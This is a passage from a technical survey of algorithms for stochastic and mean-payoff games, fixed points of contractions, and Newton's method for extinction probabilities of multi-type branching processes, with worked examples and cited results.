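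A problem with certificates for both answers is unlikely to be NP-complete, because NP would then equal coNP. For discounted and mean-payoff games without chance, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) cites a stronger result, membership in UP ∩ coUP, where each answer has exactly one valid certificate. In a stopping game, the list of values can serve as this certificate because it is the only solution of the equations, its fractions are short, and one can check it by substitution.

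### Games with rewards instead of a target

Many researchers came to this problem from games that have no chance positions. In a mean-payoff game, every arrow carries an integer reward, play never ends, and Max wants a high long-run average reward. In a discounted game, the reward at step t has weight βᵗ for some fixed β below 1. In a parity game, each position has a whole number called its priority, and Max wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Solving parity games is equivalent to model checking for the modal μ-calculus, a logic for specifying how a program should behave.

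All three reduce to reachability through a chain of reductions. A parity game becomes a mean-payoff game if every arrow out of a position with priority p gets the reward (−n)ᵖ, where n is the number of positions. When both players use memoryless strategies, the token ends up going around a simple cycle, where the reward for the highest priority outweighs the rewards for all lower priorities combined. With n = 4 and priorities 3, 2, 2 and 2, for example, the rewards are −64, 16, 16 and 16. Their sum is −16, so the average is negative and Max loses, as she does in the parity game because the highest priority is odd.

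The next step reduces mean-payoff games to discounted games. As β approaches 1, the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − β approaches the long-run average. The values of a mean-payoff game are fractions with denominators of at most n, so two different values can't be arbitrarily close, and a good enough approximation determines the exact value. If W is the largest absolute reward, choosing 1 − β of the order of 1/(n³W) is enough.

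Finally, a discounted game becomes a reachability game when we read β as the probability that play continues. Rescale a reward w to ρ = (w + W)/(2W), which lies between 0 and 1. Whenever a player takes that arrow, chance lets the token move on with probability β, sends it to the target with probability (1 − β)ρ, and sends it to a dead end with probability (1 − β)(1 − ρ). With W = 5 and β = 0.99, an arrow with reward 3 sends the token on with probability 0.99, to the target with 0.008 and to a dead end with 0.002. The equation at a Max position is now

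x_u = max over arrows of (βx_v + (1 − β)ρ),

which is the equation of the discounted game after rescaling. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability with chance would therefore solve all three kinds of game. The reverse direction is less clear for games without chance. According to *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026), nobody knows a polynomial-time reduction from mean-payoff games to parity games. Parity games also yielded first, to a quasipolynomial algorithm in 2017.

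When the games with rewards also have chance positions, there are reductions in both directions. In *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008), Gurvich and Miltersen proved that simple stochastic games and stochastic mean-payoff games are polynomial-time equivalent, whether the rewards and probabilities are written in unary or binary. Andersson and Miltersen extended the equivalence to stochastic parity and discounted games in 2009.

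The direction from reachability to mean payoff is short. To test whether the probability of reaching the target is at least a/b, put a loop on the target with reward b − a, put loops on the dead ends, and give every arrow except the target's loop the reward −a. The first part of the play doesn't affect the long-run average, so the average is b − a if the token reaches the target and −a if it never does. If p is the probability of reaching the target, the expected average is

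p(b − a) − (1 − p)a = pb − a,

which is non-negative exactly when p ≥ a/b.

Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024), in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, reduced simple stochastic games to the problem of deciding whether a semidefinite program, which extends a linear program with constraints on matrices, has an exact solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore also solve simple stochastic games.

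### Faster than exponential, with randomness or little chance

In 1995 Walter Ludwig found a randomised algorithm that is faster in the worst case than ordinary strategy iteration. Suppose that each of Max's n positions has two moves. The algorithm starts with some strategy σ and picks one of her positions at random. It then calls itself to find the best strategy that keeps σ's move at that position. If switching that move in the strategy it finds brings no improvement, that strategy is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm switches the move and starts again from the new strategy.

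This is faster because one switch can settle the move at several positions. For each position i of Max, let wᵢ be the highest total value, summed over the whole game, of any strategy that keeps σ's move at i. If the algorithm picks i and the switch helps, the new total is above wᵢ, and therefore above wⱼ for every position j with wⱼ ≤ wᵢ. The total never falls afterwards, so the algorithm never returns to σ's move at any of these positions. The expected number of switches is at most about e^(2√n). For n = 100 this is roughly 5 × 10⁸, compared with about 10³⁰ strategies.

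An algorithm whose exponent grows like √n is called subexponential. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) cites a 2026 paper with a better analysis of Random-Action-Removal, a related algorithm that also works for positions with more than two moves. In 2023, Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues still described all known deterministic algorithms as exponential in the worst case, in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*.

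Games with only k chance positions are easier. Gimbert and Horn observed in 2009 that it is enough to know how the chance positions rank by value. Suppose the ranking is c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, from highest to lowest. A player's position has value 1 if Max can force the token from there to the target before it meets any chance position. Otherwise, it has the same value as the first cᵢ for which she can force the token to the target or one of c₁, …, cᵢ before it meets any other chance position. If there is no such cᵢ, its value is 0. The values of the chance positions then satisfy k linear equations. If the solution agrees with the assumed ranking, and the token can always make progress towards the target, the values are correct.

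In the game with s and u, the coin is the only chance position to rank. Max can't force the token to the target from either s or u, because Min keeps returning it to s, but she can force it to the coin, so both positions are worth 1/2. A game with k chance positions has up to k! rankings to try, or 3,628,800 for k = 10.

Later algorithms avoid trying every ranking. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) lists a bound of O(k2ᵏ(k log k + n)) by Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen for fair coins, and a randomised algorithm by Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki for arbitrary probabilities, whose expected time is a polynomial times 2 to the power O(k). These algorithms don't help with the games without chance described above, because the reduction to reachability creates a chance position for every arrow.

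### Fixed points of contractions

The deterministic algorithms of 2026 came from a more general question about fixed points. If two vectors x and y differ by at most δ in every coordinate, then so do P(x) and P(y), because maxima, minima and averages can't enlarge the largest difference. A map with this property is called nonexpansive in the maximum norm. In Condon's stopping version of a game, the map f = (1 − ε)P multiplies the largest difference by at most 1 − ε, so it is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

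Applying f repeatedly takes very long to come within δ of the fixed point when ε is tiny, as in the converted game of the previous section. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) proved in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* that strategy iteration is fast if ε is a constant. The open question was whether an algorithm could find the fixed point in time polynomial in the number of unknowns d and in the numbers of digits of ε and δ.

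Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed in 2024 that about d²·log(1/δ) evaluations of a nonexpansive map are enough to find a point that the map moves by at most δ. However, choosing where to evaluate the map takes their algorithm exponential time. Feodorov and Haslebacher then bounded the total time by log(1/δ) raised to the power O(√d·log d). Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) point out in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that this gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games.

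*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) reduced the exponent to O(log² d). Its algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point x*. In each round it cuts an eighth off one end of every side, so the number of rounds is proportional to the number of digits required. It must not cut off the end that contains x*, but if x* is in the middle of a side, it can cut either end.

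To choose the ends, the algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves. It holds one half at the centre of the current box and solves the smaller fixed-point problem for the other half, then swaps the halves and does the same. Together the two solutions show which end to keep, but they are reliable only when x* is extremely close to an end. The algorithm then repeats this test on different boxes and takes a weighted vote. This is boosting, a machine-learning technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one, and it makes the answers reliable for an eighth of each side.

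OpenAI's model independently found quasipolynomial-time algorithms. A preprint dated 25 September 2026 covers mean-payoff games without chance, and one dated 5 October covers turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games in general. Given integer rewards and rational probabilities written in binary, the October algorithm finds all positions with a non-negative value. It is deterministic and uses 2 to the power O((log(L + 2))²) bit operations, where L is the total input length. Using the rewards b − a and −a from above, it decides whether a reachability value is at least a/b.

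For an input of a million bits, ignoring constants, the exponent (log₂ L)² is about 400, while √L is 1,000. Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI's algorithms rely on the structure of games, particularly monotonicity, while their own method works for every nonexpansive map and needs only a way to evaluate it.

### A polynomial-time algorithm

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 28 November 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which include turn-based games. The entry does not link to a manuscript, but the paper by Lu and colleagues contains the main step of such an algorithm. They adapted this step from a preprint on linear programming that OpenAI released on 24 November.

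It starts from a simple fact about contractions. Let v be the fixed point of f, evaluate f at some point x, and let i be the coordinate in which x is furthest from v. Since f(x) is closer to v than x is,

|fᵢ(x) − vᵢ| ≤ (1 − ε)·|xᵢ − vᵢ|.

So fᵢ(x) lies on the same side of xᵢ as vᵢ does. Comparing f(x) with x therefore gives a direction, up or down, for every coordinate. The direction is correct for the coordinate furthest off but may be wrong for all the others, and we can't tell from the comparison which coordinate is furthest off.

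OpenAI's theorem on extremal prices shows that such unreliable directions are enough. In the version by Lu and colleagues, the algorithm proposes a vector of prices and receives a direction for each price. Each of several hidden demands requires some coordinate to be at least or at most some integer. The directions have to be right only at coordinates where a demand is missed by the most. The algorithm finds a vector that meets all the demands, in time polynomial in d and the number of digits of the largest demand. If the demands bound each coordinate just below and just above vᵢ, on a fine enough grid, the output is close to v.

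The proof uses a betting market in which many experts start with equal wealth and each guesses the demands on up to five coordinates. The algorithm proposes the prices that minimize the wealth-weighted sum of the experts' possible gains, each calculated from that expert's own guesses. It then raises the wealth of experts whose guesses agree with the directions it receives and lowers the wealth of the others. This choice of prices ensures that total wealth never grows. If the final prices missed a demand, some experts with correct guesses would have become richer than the whole market, which is impossible. There are exponentially many experts, but the algorithm can handle them in polynomially many groups whose members behave alike.

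Lu and colleagues use this to show that one can approximate the fixed point of a contraction in time polynomial in d and in the numbers of digits of ε and the desired error. They apply the result to games without chance, but the proof works for any contraction. The result gives exact values for a reachability game as follows, where M = qʳ is the previous section's bound on the denominators of the values.

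1. Choose ε so small that the values of the stopping version differ from the original ones by less than 1/(4M²). A polynomial number of digits is enough.
2. Approximate the fixed point of (1 − ε)P with an error of at most 1/(4M²).
3. The total error is now below 1/(2M²), so the continued-fraction algorithm recovers the exact values.

All three steps take polynomial time, so deciding whether the value is at least 1/2 is in P. The reductions above extend this result to parity, mean-payoff and discounted games, with or without chance. This answers a question that Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan asked in 1988 about mean-payoff games.

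Optimal strategies for a reachability game are easy to compute from its values, provided that Max breaks ties so as to make progress towards the target. The values are much less help in mean-payoff games. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* proves that computing optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game.

The algorithm is impractical. The bound on the number of price vectors it tries is on the order of d⁶⁰ times a logarithm, and d⁶⁰ is already 10⁶⁰ for ten unknowns.

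### Counting operations instead of bits

The running time of this algorithm grows with the number of digits in the probabilities. The same was true of linear programming for decades. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time but performs more arithmetic operations when the input numbers are longer. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm would depend only on the number of variables and constraints. Stephen Smale included finding such an algorithm in his list of problems for the twenty-first century, and OpenAI's preprint of 24 November solves this problem.

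Researchers had expected such an algorithm to help with games, but by another route. By a 2014 theorem, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time if it were combinatorial, a condition that many pivoting methods meet. The best-known pivoting method, the simplex method, walks from corner to corner along the edges of the region that the constraints allow. On the same day, OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. As Huiberts notes, this means the shortest walk between two corners can be longer than any polynomial bound, so the simplex method in this textbook form can't run in polynomial time. The search procedure with extremal prices applies to games without using such a walk.

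Lu and colleagues obtained a strongly polynomial algorithm for games with rewards and a fixed number k of chance positions. It finds exact values and optimal strategies in N to the power O(2ᵏ) operations, where N is 2 plus the number of positions and arrows. The rewards and probabilities may be any real numbers, and an operation is an exact addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison. Earlier algorithms for a fixed k took time proportional to the largest reward, which can be exponential in its number of digits. In plain reachability games, the rewards are only 0 and 1, and the older bounds for few chance positions are better.

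The algorithm first solves discounted games without chance. It keeps one strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. The value lies between the two guarantees. Each round uses one approximate fixed-point computation, made exact by linear programming, to find new strategies that at least halve the largest gap between the guarantees. With halving alone, the number of rounds could grow with the number of digits in the rewards. But every possible gap is a sum of a few terms from a short list. Lu and colleagues prove that all such sums lie in polynomially many narrow ranges, however large the rewards are, so the gap must be 0 after polynomially many rounds.

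The algorithm then adds the chance positions one at a time. Suppose that a chance position c sends the token to the target, to a dead end or to s, with probability 1/3 each. At s, Max can return to c or move to a position worth 0.4. Replace c by an end point with an unknown value x. Then s is worth max(x, 0.4), and x is correct when

g(x) = 1/3 + (1/3)·max(x, 0.4) − x

is 0. To solve the game, one has to know whether the correct x is above 0.4. Since g is decreasing, it is enough to compute g(0.4), which is about 0.07. This is positive, so the correct x is larger than 0.4, Max should return to c, and x = 1/3 + x/3 gives x = 1/2.

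In general, the algorithm runs the solver for k − 1 chance positions, treating x as a symbol. To compare two expressions that contain x, it does a trial run with a specific number for x, as with 0.4 here. Each comparison may need a full run of the smaller solver, so each additional chance position roughly squares the running time, which is why the exponent contains 2ᵏ. Finally, the algorithm extends the result to mean payoff by choosing a β so close to 1 that increasing it further doesn't change the optimal strategies.

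## Branching processes without players: Newton's method for extinction probabilities

A branching process has no players, so its equations contain products but no max or min. Their solutions can be irrational, so an algorithm can only approximate them. Value iteration still converges to the right solution, but on some very simple equations each additional binary digit of accuracy doubles the number of rounds. Newton's method is much faster, and a 2012 algorithm based on it approximates every extinction probability in polynomial time.

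### Several types of individual

A branching process with several types has a list of rules for each type. A rule consists of a probability and a collection of children, which may be empty. In every generation, each individual independently picks one of its type's rules at random, and all the children form the next generation.

Suppose there are three types, X, Y and Z. An X leaves an X and a Y with probability 0.4 and otherwise no children. A Y leaves an X and a Y with probability 0.3, a Y and a Z with probability 0.4, and otherwise no children. A Z leaves an X and a Z with probability 0.3 and otherwise no children. If x, y and z are the probabilities that the descendants of a single X, Y or Z die out, then

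x = 0.6 + 0.4xy
y = 0.3 + 0.3xy + 0.4yz
z = 0.7 + 0.3xz.

The polynomial for each type has one term per rule, which is the rule's probability times the product of the children's unknowns. The coefficients in each equation add up to 1, so the system is a PPS.

As with a single type, the iterate Pᵏ(0) gives the probability that generation k is empty, because generation k + 1 is empty exactly when each child of the first individual has no descendants k generations later. These iterates converge to the extinction probabilities, which form the least fixed point q*.

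Conversely, every PPS comes from a branching process. If the coefficients of an equation add up to less than 1, we can assign the missing probability to a rule that produces a new type of individual, which always leaves two copies of itself and so never dies out.

Stochastic context-free grammars lead to the same equations. These grammars generate strings by replacing symbols at random, and researchers use them to model sentences and biological sequences. Esparza and colleagues introduce the system above through a grammar that replaces X by XY with probability 0.4 and by the letter a with probability 0.6, with similar rules for Y and Z. Letters are never replaced, so the process ends when no X, Y or Z is left, which corresponds to extinction. A grammar replaces one symbol at a time, while all the individuals of a generation reproduce at once, but the order does not affect whether the symbols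 run out. Etessami and Yannakakis give efficient translations in both directions in *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations*.

### The Newton step

Value iteration replaces x by P(x). Newton's method instead replaces P by its linear approximation at x and solves the resulting linear system. Let P'(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of Pᵢ with respect to xⱼ. Near x, P(y) is approximately P(x) + P'(x)(y − x). Setting this equal to y and solving for y gives the next iterate,

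N(x) = x + (I − P'(x))⁻¹(P(x) − x),

where I is the identity matrix. With a single unknown, the inverse is just division by 1 − P'(x).

For the equation x = 1/3 + (2/3)x², whose least solution is 1/2, the derivative is (4/3)x and the step simplifies to N(x) = (1 − 2x²)/(3 − 4x). Starting from 0, the iterates are

1/3, 7/15, 127/255, 32767/65535, …

The first four Newton iterates are 1/6, 1/30, 1/510 and 1/131070 away from 1/2, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. Value iteration multiplies the error by about 2/3 in each round and takes 25 rounds to get as close as the fourth of these iterates.

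Newton's method converges more slowly on the equation x = 1/2 + (1/2)x², which describes an individual that leaves no children or two children with equal probability. The equation's only solution is 1. The Newton step is now N(x) = (1 + x)/2, so the iterates are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each step halves the error, adding one correct bit. The number of correct digits no longer doubles with each step because the derivative at the solution is 1, so the divisor 1 − P'(x) tends to 0 as x approaches the solution.

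Value iteration converges much more slowly on this equation. One round changes an error of e into e − e²/2, so progress slows as the error shrinks. The iterates reach 0.920 after 20 rounds, 0.990 after 200 and 0.9990 after 2,000, whereas Newton's method reaches 0.9990 after 10 steps. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that value iteration needs at least 2ᵏ⁻³ rounds to get k correct bits.

### Why the iterates rise and never overshoot

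On other equations, Newton's method may divide by zero, and it diverges on some cubic polynomials in one unknown. Non-negative coefficients prevent both failures, provided that one first removes every unknown whose value is 0. Without this step, the method could fail on an equation such as x = x, where 1 − P'(x) is 0 and the Newton step is undefined.

Etessami and Yannakakis proved convergence for a version of the method that splits the system into groups of mutually dependent unknowns and solves one group at a time. Esparza, Kiefer and Luttenberger (2010), in *Computing the Least Fixed Point of Positive Polynomial Systems*, proved that the ordinary method converges without this splitting. They first show that at each iterate x, with B = P'(x), the inverse of I − B equals the infinite sum I + B + B² + …. The Newton step is therefore

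N(x) = x + (P(x) − x) + B(P(x) − x) + B²(P(x) − x) + ….

Suppose that x ≤ q* and x ≤ P(x), as holds at the start, where x = 0. Then every term added to x is non-negative, so N(x) ≥ x. Since x and the first added term sum to P(x), a Newton step gets at least as far as a round of value iteration from the same point.

To see that N(x) stays below q*, note that P grows at least as fast as its linear approximation: P(x + u) ≥ P(x) + Bu for every u ≥ 0. This holds because the coefficients are non-negative. Applying the inequality d times shows that Bᵈ(P(x) − x) is at most Pᵈ⁺¹(x) − Pᵈ(x). Hence

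N(x) ≤ x + (P(x) − x) + (P²(x) − P(x)) + ….

The terms on the right cancel in pairs, leaving the limit of Pᵈ(x), which is q*.

The same inequality shows that P(N(x)) ≥ N(x), because the linear approximation at x takes the value N(x) at the point N(x). The conditions therefore hold at the next step too. The iterates keep rising, stay at or below q*, and are at least as large as those of value iteration, so they converge to q*.

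### How many steps before each one adds a bit

We also need to know how many Newton steps give a required accuracy. Esparza, Kiefer and Luttenberger say that an approximation has i valid bits if the error in each coordinate is at most 2⁻ⁱ times the true value. They first consider strongly connected systems, in which every unknown depends directly or indirectly on every other. Each such system has a threshold t such that t + i Newton steps give at least i valid bits.

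The bounds on t apply when no term has degree above 2. Suppose there are n equations whose coefficients are ratios of m-bit integers, and let q_min be the smallest extinction probability. Then t can be 4mn + 3n·log₂(1/q_min), rounded up. Since q_min can be extremely small, the bound in terms of m and n alone is 4mn·2ⁿ, which is exponential in n. If individuals of every type have some chance of leaving no children, t = 2m(n + 1) is enough.

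The example with X, Y and Z has n = 3 and m = 4, so t = 32 is enough. A sharper form of the bound gives t ≤ 6 for this system. The 14th Newton iterate, about (0.983, 0.974, 0.993), therefore has at least 8 valid bits. The true values are at most 1/256 higher, so they are all below 1. Without an error bound, no number of iterations could prove this, because the iterates would stay below 1 even if the solution were (1, 1, 1).

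The proof measures the error against a fixed vector. *Convergence Thresholds of Newton's Method for Monotone Polynomial Equations* (Esparza, Kiefer and Luttenberger, 2008) calls a vector d with positive entries a cone vector if P'(q*)d ≤ d. It shows that if the error q* − x is at most λd for some number λ, then the error after one more Newton step is at most (λ/2)d.

For polynomials of degree at most 2, this follows from an exact formula for the new error:

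q* − N(x) = (I − P'(x))⁻¹ · ½(P'(q*) − P'(x)) · (q* − x).

Replacing q* − x by its upper bound λd and writing P'(q*) − P'(x) as (I − P'(x)) − (I − P'(q*)) gives

q* − N(x) ≤ (λ/2)·[d − (I − P'(x))⁻¹(I − P'(q*))d].

The vector subtracted inside the brackets is non-negative because d is a cone vector, so the right-hand side is at most (λ/2)d.

The bound thus halves at every step, but it may start very large. If one entry of d is tiny compared with the others, λ must be very large for λd to cover the initial error, and the bound takes many steps to become useful. Strong connection limits how unequal the entries can be, since a very small entry requires a very small coefficient or a long chain of dependencies.

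Without strong connection, Newton's method can be very slow even when all the coefficients are simple. Esparza and colleagues give this family of systems:

x₁ = 1/2 + (1/2)x₁²
x₂ = (1/4)x₁² + (1/2)x₁x₂ + (1/4)x₂²
…
xₙ = (1/4)xₙ₋₁² + (1/2)xₙ₋₁xₙ + (1/4)xₙ².

All the values are 1. Newton's method gains one bit of accuracy per step on the first equation, but each later equation magnifies the error. If x₁ is too low by δ, then x₂ is too low by at least √δ, x₃ by at least δ^(1/4), and so on. After ten steps x₁ is off by 1/1024, but x₂ is off by at least 1/32, x₃ by at least 0.17 and x₄ by at least 0.42. With 11 equations, x₁₁ is still at most 1/2 after 1,024 steps.

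For systems that are not strongly connected, the 2010 paper shows that each additional bit of accuracy eventually takes at most n·2ⁿ steps. It gives no bound on how many steps pass before this rate begins.

### A polynomial-time algorithm

Every value in the slow family is exactly 1, so removing the unknowns with value 1 removes the whole family. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012) showed in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* that Newton's method is fast on every PPS once the unknowns with value 0 or 1 have been removed. Before their paper, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm even for telling an extinction probability close to 0 from one close to 1.

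The algorithm first puts the system in a normal form, in which each equation is either linear or a product of two unknowns, xᵢ = xⱼxₖ. For example, x = 1/3 + (2/3)x² becomes x = 1/3 + (2/3)y and y = x·x. Repeated squaring handles high powers, so x¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 14 products, nine to compute x², x⁴, …, x⁵¹² and five to multiply the needed ones together. The new system is at most a constant factor longer than the old one, and the original unknowns keep their values.

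### Finding the values that are exactly 0 or 1

The next step is to eliminate the unknowns whose values are 0 or 1 by substituting these values into the remaining equations. The zeros belong to the types that cannot have a finite family tree. They are easy to find because an unknown has value 0 exactly when it is still 0 after n rounds of value iteration, and this depends only on which coefficients are non-zero.

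Whether an extinction probability equals 1 also depends on the size of the coefficients. With a single type that has some chance of leaving no children, extinction is certain exactly when the average number of children is at most 1. For x = 1/2 + (1/2)x², the average is 1, so the extinction probability is 1. For x = 1/3 + (2/3)x², the average is 4/3, so the extinction probability is below 1.

With several types, the matrix A = P'(1) replaces the average. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of type-j children of a type-i individual. The spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which the expected population grows per generation. Suppose the system is strongly connected, the coefficients in each equation sum to 1, and no value is 0. Then all the values are 1 if the spectral radius is at most 1, and all are below 1 otherwise.

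Etessami and Yannakakis prove both directions. If the spectral radius is at most 1, the expected population stays bounded, so the population has probability 0 of growing without limit. It also cannot return to the same non-empty composition infinitely often, because each time it has at least a fixed positive chance of dying out soon afterwards, so it must go extinct. For the other direction, they use their analysis of Newton's method, which shows that P'(x) has a spectral radius below 1 whenever x is below q* in every coordinate. By continuity, the spectral radius of P'(q*) is at most 1, so if P'(1) has a spectral radius above 1, q* must differ from 1.

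A system that is not strongly connected splits into groups of mutually dependent unknowns. The algorithm processes each group after the groups it depends on. If a group depends on an unknown whose value is below 1, or if the coefficients in one of its equations add up to less than 1, then all its values are below 1. Otherwise, the algorithm sets the unknowns from earlier groups to 1. If the group is a single unknown that does not depend on itself, its value is then 1. For any other group, the algorithm applies the spectral test.

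The criterion goes back to Kolmogorov and Sevastyanov in the 1940s and 1950s, but Etessami and Yannakakis found no complete proof in English, and some later statements of it were wrong. One source of error is a type that never dies out even though its population doesn't grow. For example, if each individual always leaves exactly one child, the spectral radius is 1 and the extinction probability is 0. Removing the zeros first handles this case.

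Etessami and Yannakakis used linear programming to compare the spectral radius with 1. Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer (2009), in *Computing Least Fixed Points of Probabilistic Systems of Polynomials*, replaced this with ordinary elimination, which takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations however long the coefficients are. For a strongly connected group, their test goes as follows:

1. Look for a non-zero vector v with Av = v. If there is one, the spectral radius is at most 1 exactly when the entries of v are all positive or all negative.
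2. If there is none, solve v = Av + 1, where 1 is the all-ones vector. The spectral radius is at most 1 exactly when every entry of v is at least 1.

The second step has a simple interpretation. When the spectral radius is below 1, v is the sum 1 + A1 + A²1 + …, which gives the expected total number of individuals in all generations, including the first individual. For X, Y and Z, the equations are

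v_X = 0.4v_X + 0.4v_Y + 1
v_Y = 0.3v_X + 0.7v_Y + 0.4v_Z + 1
v_Z = 0.3v_X + 0.3v_Z + 1.

The only solution is v_X = −325/3, v_Y = −165 and v_Z = −45. A population can't have a negative expected size, so the spectral radius is above 1 (it is about 1.0085), and all three extinction probabilities are below 1. This check requires solving one linear system, whereas Newton's method requires 14 steps and an error bound.

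Exact arithmetic is important here. Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer tested a family of systems whose values are just below 1. With seven equations, the last value is only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1, too close to 1 for double-precision arithmetic to distinguish. PReMo, which runs Newton's method in floating-point arithmetic, wrongly reported values of at least 1. With 1,000 equations, the elimination test took 29 seconds in exact arithmetic, while exact linear programming took more than two hours.

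The difference between an extinction probability of 1 and one just below 1 can also matter physically. One example models neutrons in a ball of radioactive material, where extinction means that a neutron does not set off a chain reaction. Spontaneous fission releases many neutrons every second, so even a very small chance that each one sets off a chain reaction soon leads to an explosion. The critical radius is the largest radius at which the extinction probability is still exactly 1. Binary search can find it by applying the test for value 1 at each step.

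### Iterating and rounding down

After the removals, every remaining value lies strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm then runs Newton's method from 0. Let |P| be the number of unknowns plus the total number of bits in the coefficients and exponents. Etessami and colleagues proved that after j + 4|P| steps the error is at most 2⁻ʲ in every coordinate, whether or not the system is strongly connected.

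Their proof uses the halving argument with a new cone vector, d = 1 − q*, which lists the probabilities of survival. It has positive entries because all the 1s are gone. It is a cone vector because P grows at least as fast as its linear approximation at q*, so that

P'(q*)(1 − q*) ≤ P(1) − P(q*) ≤ 1 − q*.

The last inequality holds because the coefficients in each equation add up to at most 1. The earlier proofs for strongly connected systems used an eigenvector of P'(q*) as d, which gave only exponential bounds.

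It remains to bound the entries of 1 − q* from below. Etessami and colleagues proved that every remaining entry of q* is at most 1 − 2^(−4|P|). The initial error is q*, which is therefore at most 2^(4|P|)·(1 − q*). Each step halves this bound, so after j + 4|P| steps the error is at most 2^(−j)·(1 − q*).

There is no similar limit on how close a value can be to 0. In the system x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on, the 11th value is 2 to the power −1024. This causes no trouble, because the algorithm only guarantees a small absolute error, and 0 is very close to such a value.

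The bound on the number of steps does not by itself bound the running time, because in exact arithmetic the fractions can double in length at every step, as in the sequence 1/3, 7/15, 127/255, 32767/65535. After each step, the algorithm therefore rounds every coordinate down to a multiple of 2⁻ʰ, where h = j + 2 + 4|P|. Etessami and colleagues proved that after h of these rounded steps the error is at most 2⁻ʲ.

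With h = 10, for example, the rounded iterates for x = 1/3 + (2/3)x² are 341/1024, 477/1024, 509/1024 and 511/1024. The sequence then stays at 511/1024, which is 1/1024 below the solution.

Rounding down is safe because the Newton step is defined at every point between 0 and q*, and the exact error formula shows that the step never goes above q*. Rounding up could push the iterate past q*, where these guarantees no longer hold. Rounding down can violate x ≤ P(x), so a coordinate may occasionally decrease from one step to the next, but the halving argument does not depend on that property.

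A single rounding adds at most 2⁻ʰ to the error in each coordinate, which is at most 2^(4|P|−h)·(1 − q*). Each later step halves this contribution, so all the roundings together contribute less than 2^(4|P|+1−h) = 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾, half of the permitted error.

Both parts of the argument fail if the 1s are not removed. If some value is 1, the corresponding entry of 1 − q* is 0, so 1 − q* is not a cone vector. Rounding can also make the result badly wrong. Suppose a program solving the slow family with 11 equations stores x₁ as 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The remaining ten equations take square roots of the error one after another, so their least solution has x₁₁ below 0.07, although the correct value is 1. Storing x₁ accurately enough would take a number of digits exponential in the number of equations. The test for value 1 avoids this problem because it finds that all the values in this family are 1, so Newton's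 method is not needed.

Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer had taken a more practical approach to rounding errors. Their program computes lower and upper bounds with limited precision, checks each result, and repeats the computation with more digits if the check fails. For the neutron model, it found bounds within 0.0001 of each other in less time than exact linear programming needed just to decide whether the value was 1. They did not prove a polynomial bound on the program's running time.

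The 2012 algorithm can also be used to approximate the probability that a given grammar produces a given string. The standard method requires a grammar in Chomsky normal form, where a symbol turns into either two symbols or a single letter, apart from a special rule for the empty string. Converting a stochastic grammar to this form can require irrational probabilities even if all the original ones are rational. Etessami and colleagues approximate them by finding the probabilities that certain auxiliary grammars finish. This gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the probability of a string for every stochastic context-free grammar.

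### Exact thresholds

Deciding whether an extinction probability exceeds a given number r can require more than an approximation. If r is 0 or 1, the tests for these values decide this in polynomial time. For other values of r, Etessami and Yannakakis found a polynomial-time algorithm for processes with a fixed number of types, if the rules list the children one by one. The algorithm relies on the existential theory of the reals being in P when the number of variables is fixed.

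When the number of types is not fixed, deciding whether an extinction probability exceeds r is exactly as hard as PosSLP. Etessami and Yannakakis first proved that it is at least as hard. Etessami and colleagues then combined two bounds in an addendum to the 2012 paper to prove that it is no harder.

The first bound shows that Newton's method eventually gains much more than one bit of accuracy per step. With the 0s and 1s removed, the error after 32|P| + 2 + 2i steps is at most 2 to the power −2ⁱ. The second bound shows that an extinction probability not equal to r differs from it by at least 2 to the power −c·5ⁿ, where n is the number of unknowns and c is polynomial in the length of the input. If i is slightly larger than log₂(c·5ⁿ), which is only about 2.3n + log₂ c, the Newton iterate is accurate enough that it exceeds r exactly when the true value does.

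Each Newton step takes polynomially many arithmetic operations, and keeping numerators and denominators separate removes the divisions. A short straight-line program can therefore compute an integer that is positive exactly when the iterate exceeds r. Deciding whether this integer is positive is an instance of PosSLP, so Meiburg's upper bound for PosSLP applies.

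## Recursive probabilistic programs: why some systems are hard to solve

Branching processes can model recursive programs whose procedures return no information except that they have finished. If a procedure can return different answers and the caller's next step depends on the answer, the coefficients of an equation may add up to more than 1. The equations then no longer form a PPS, and computing even the first digit of a solution may be hard.

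### Procedures with several exits

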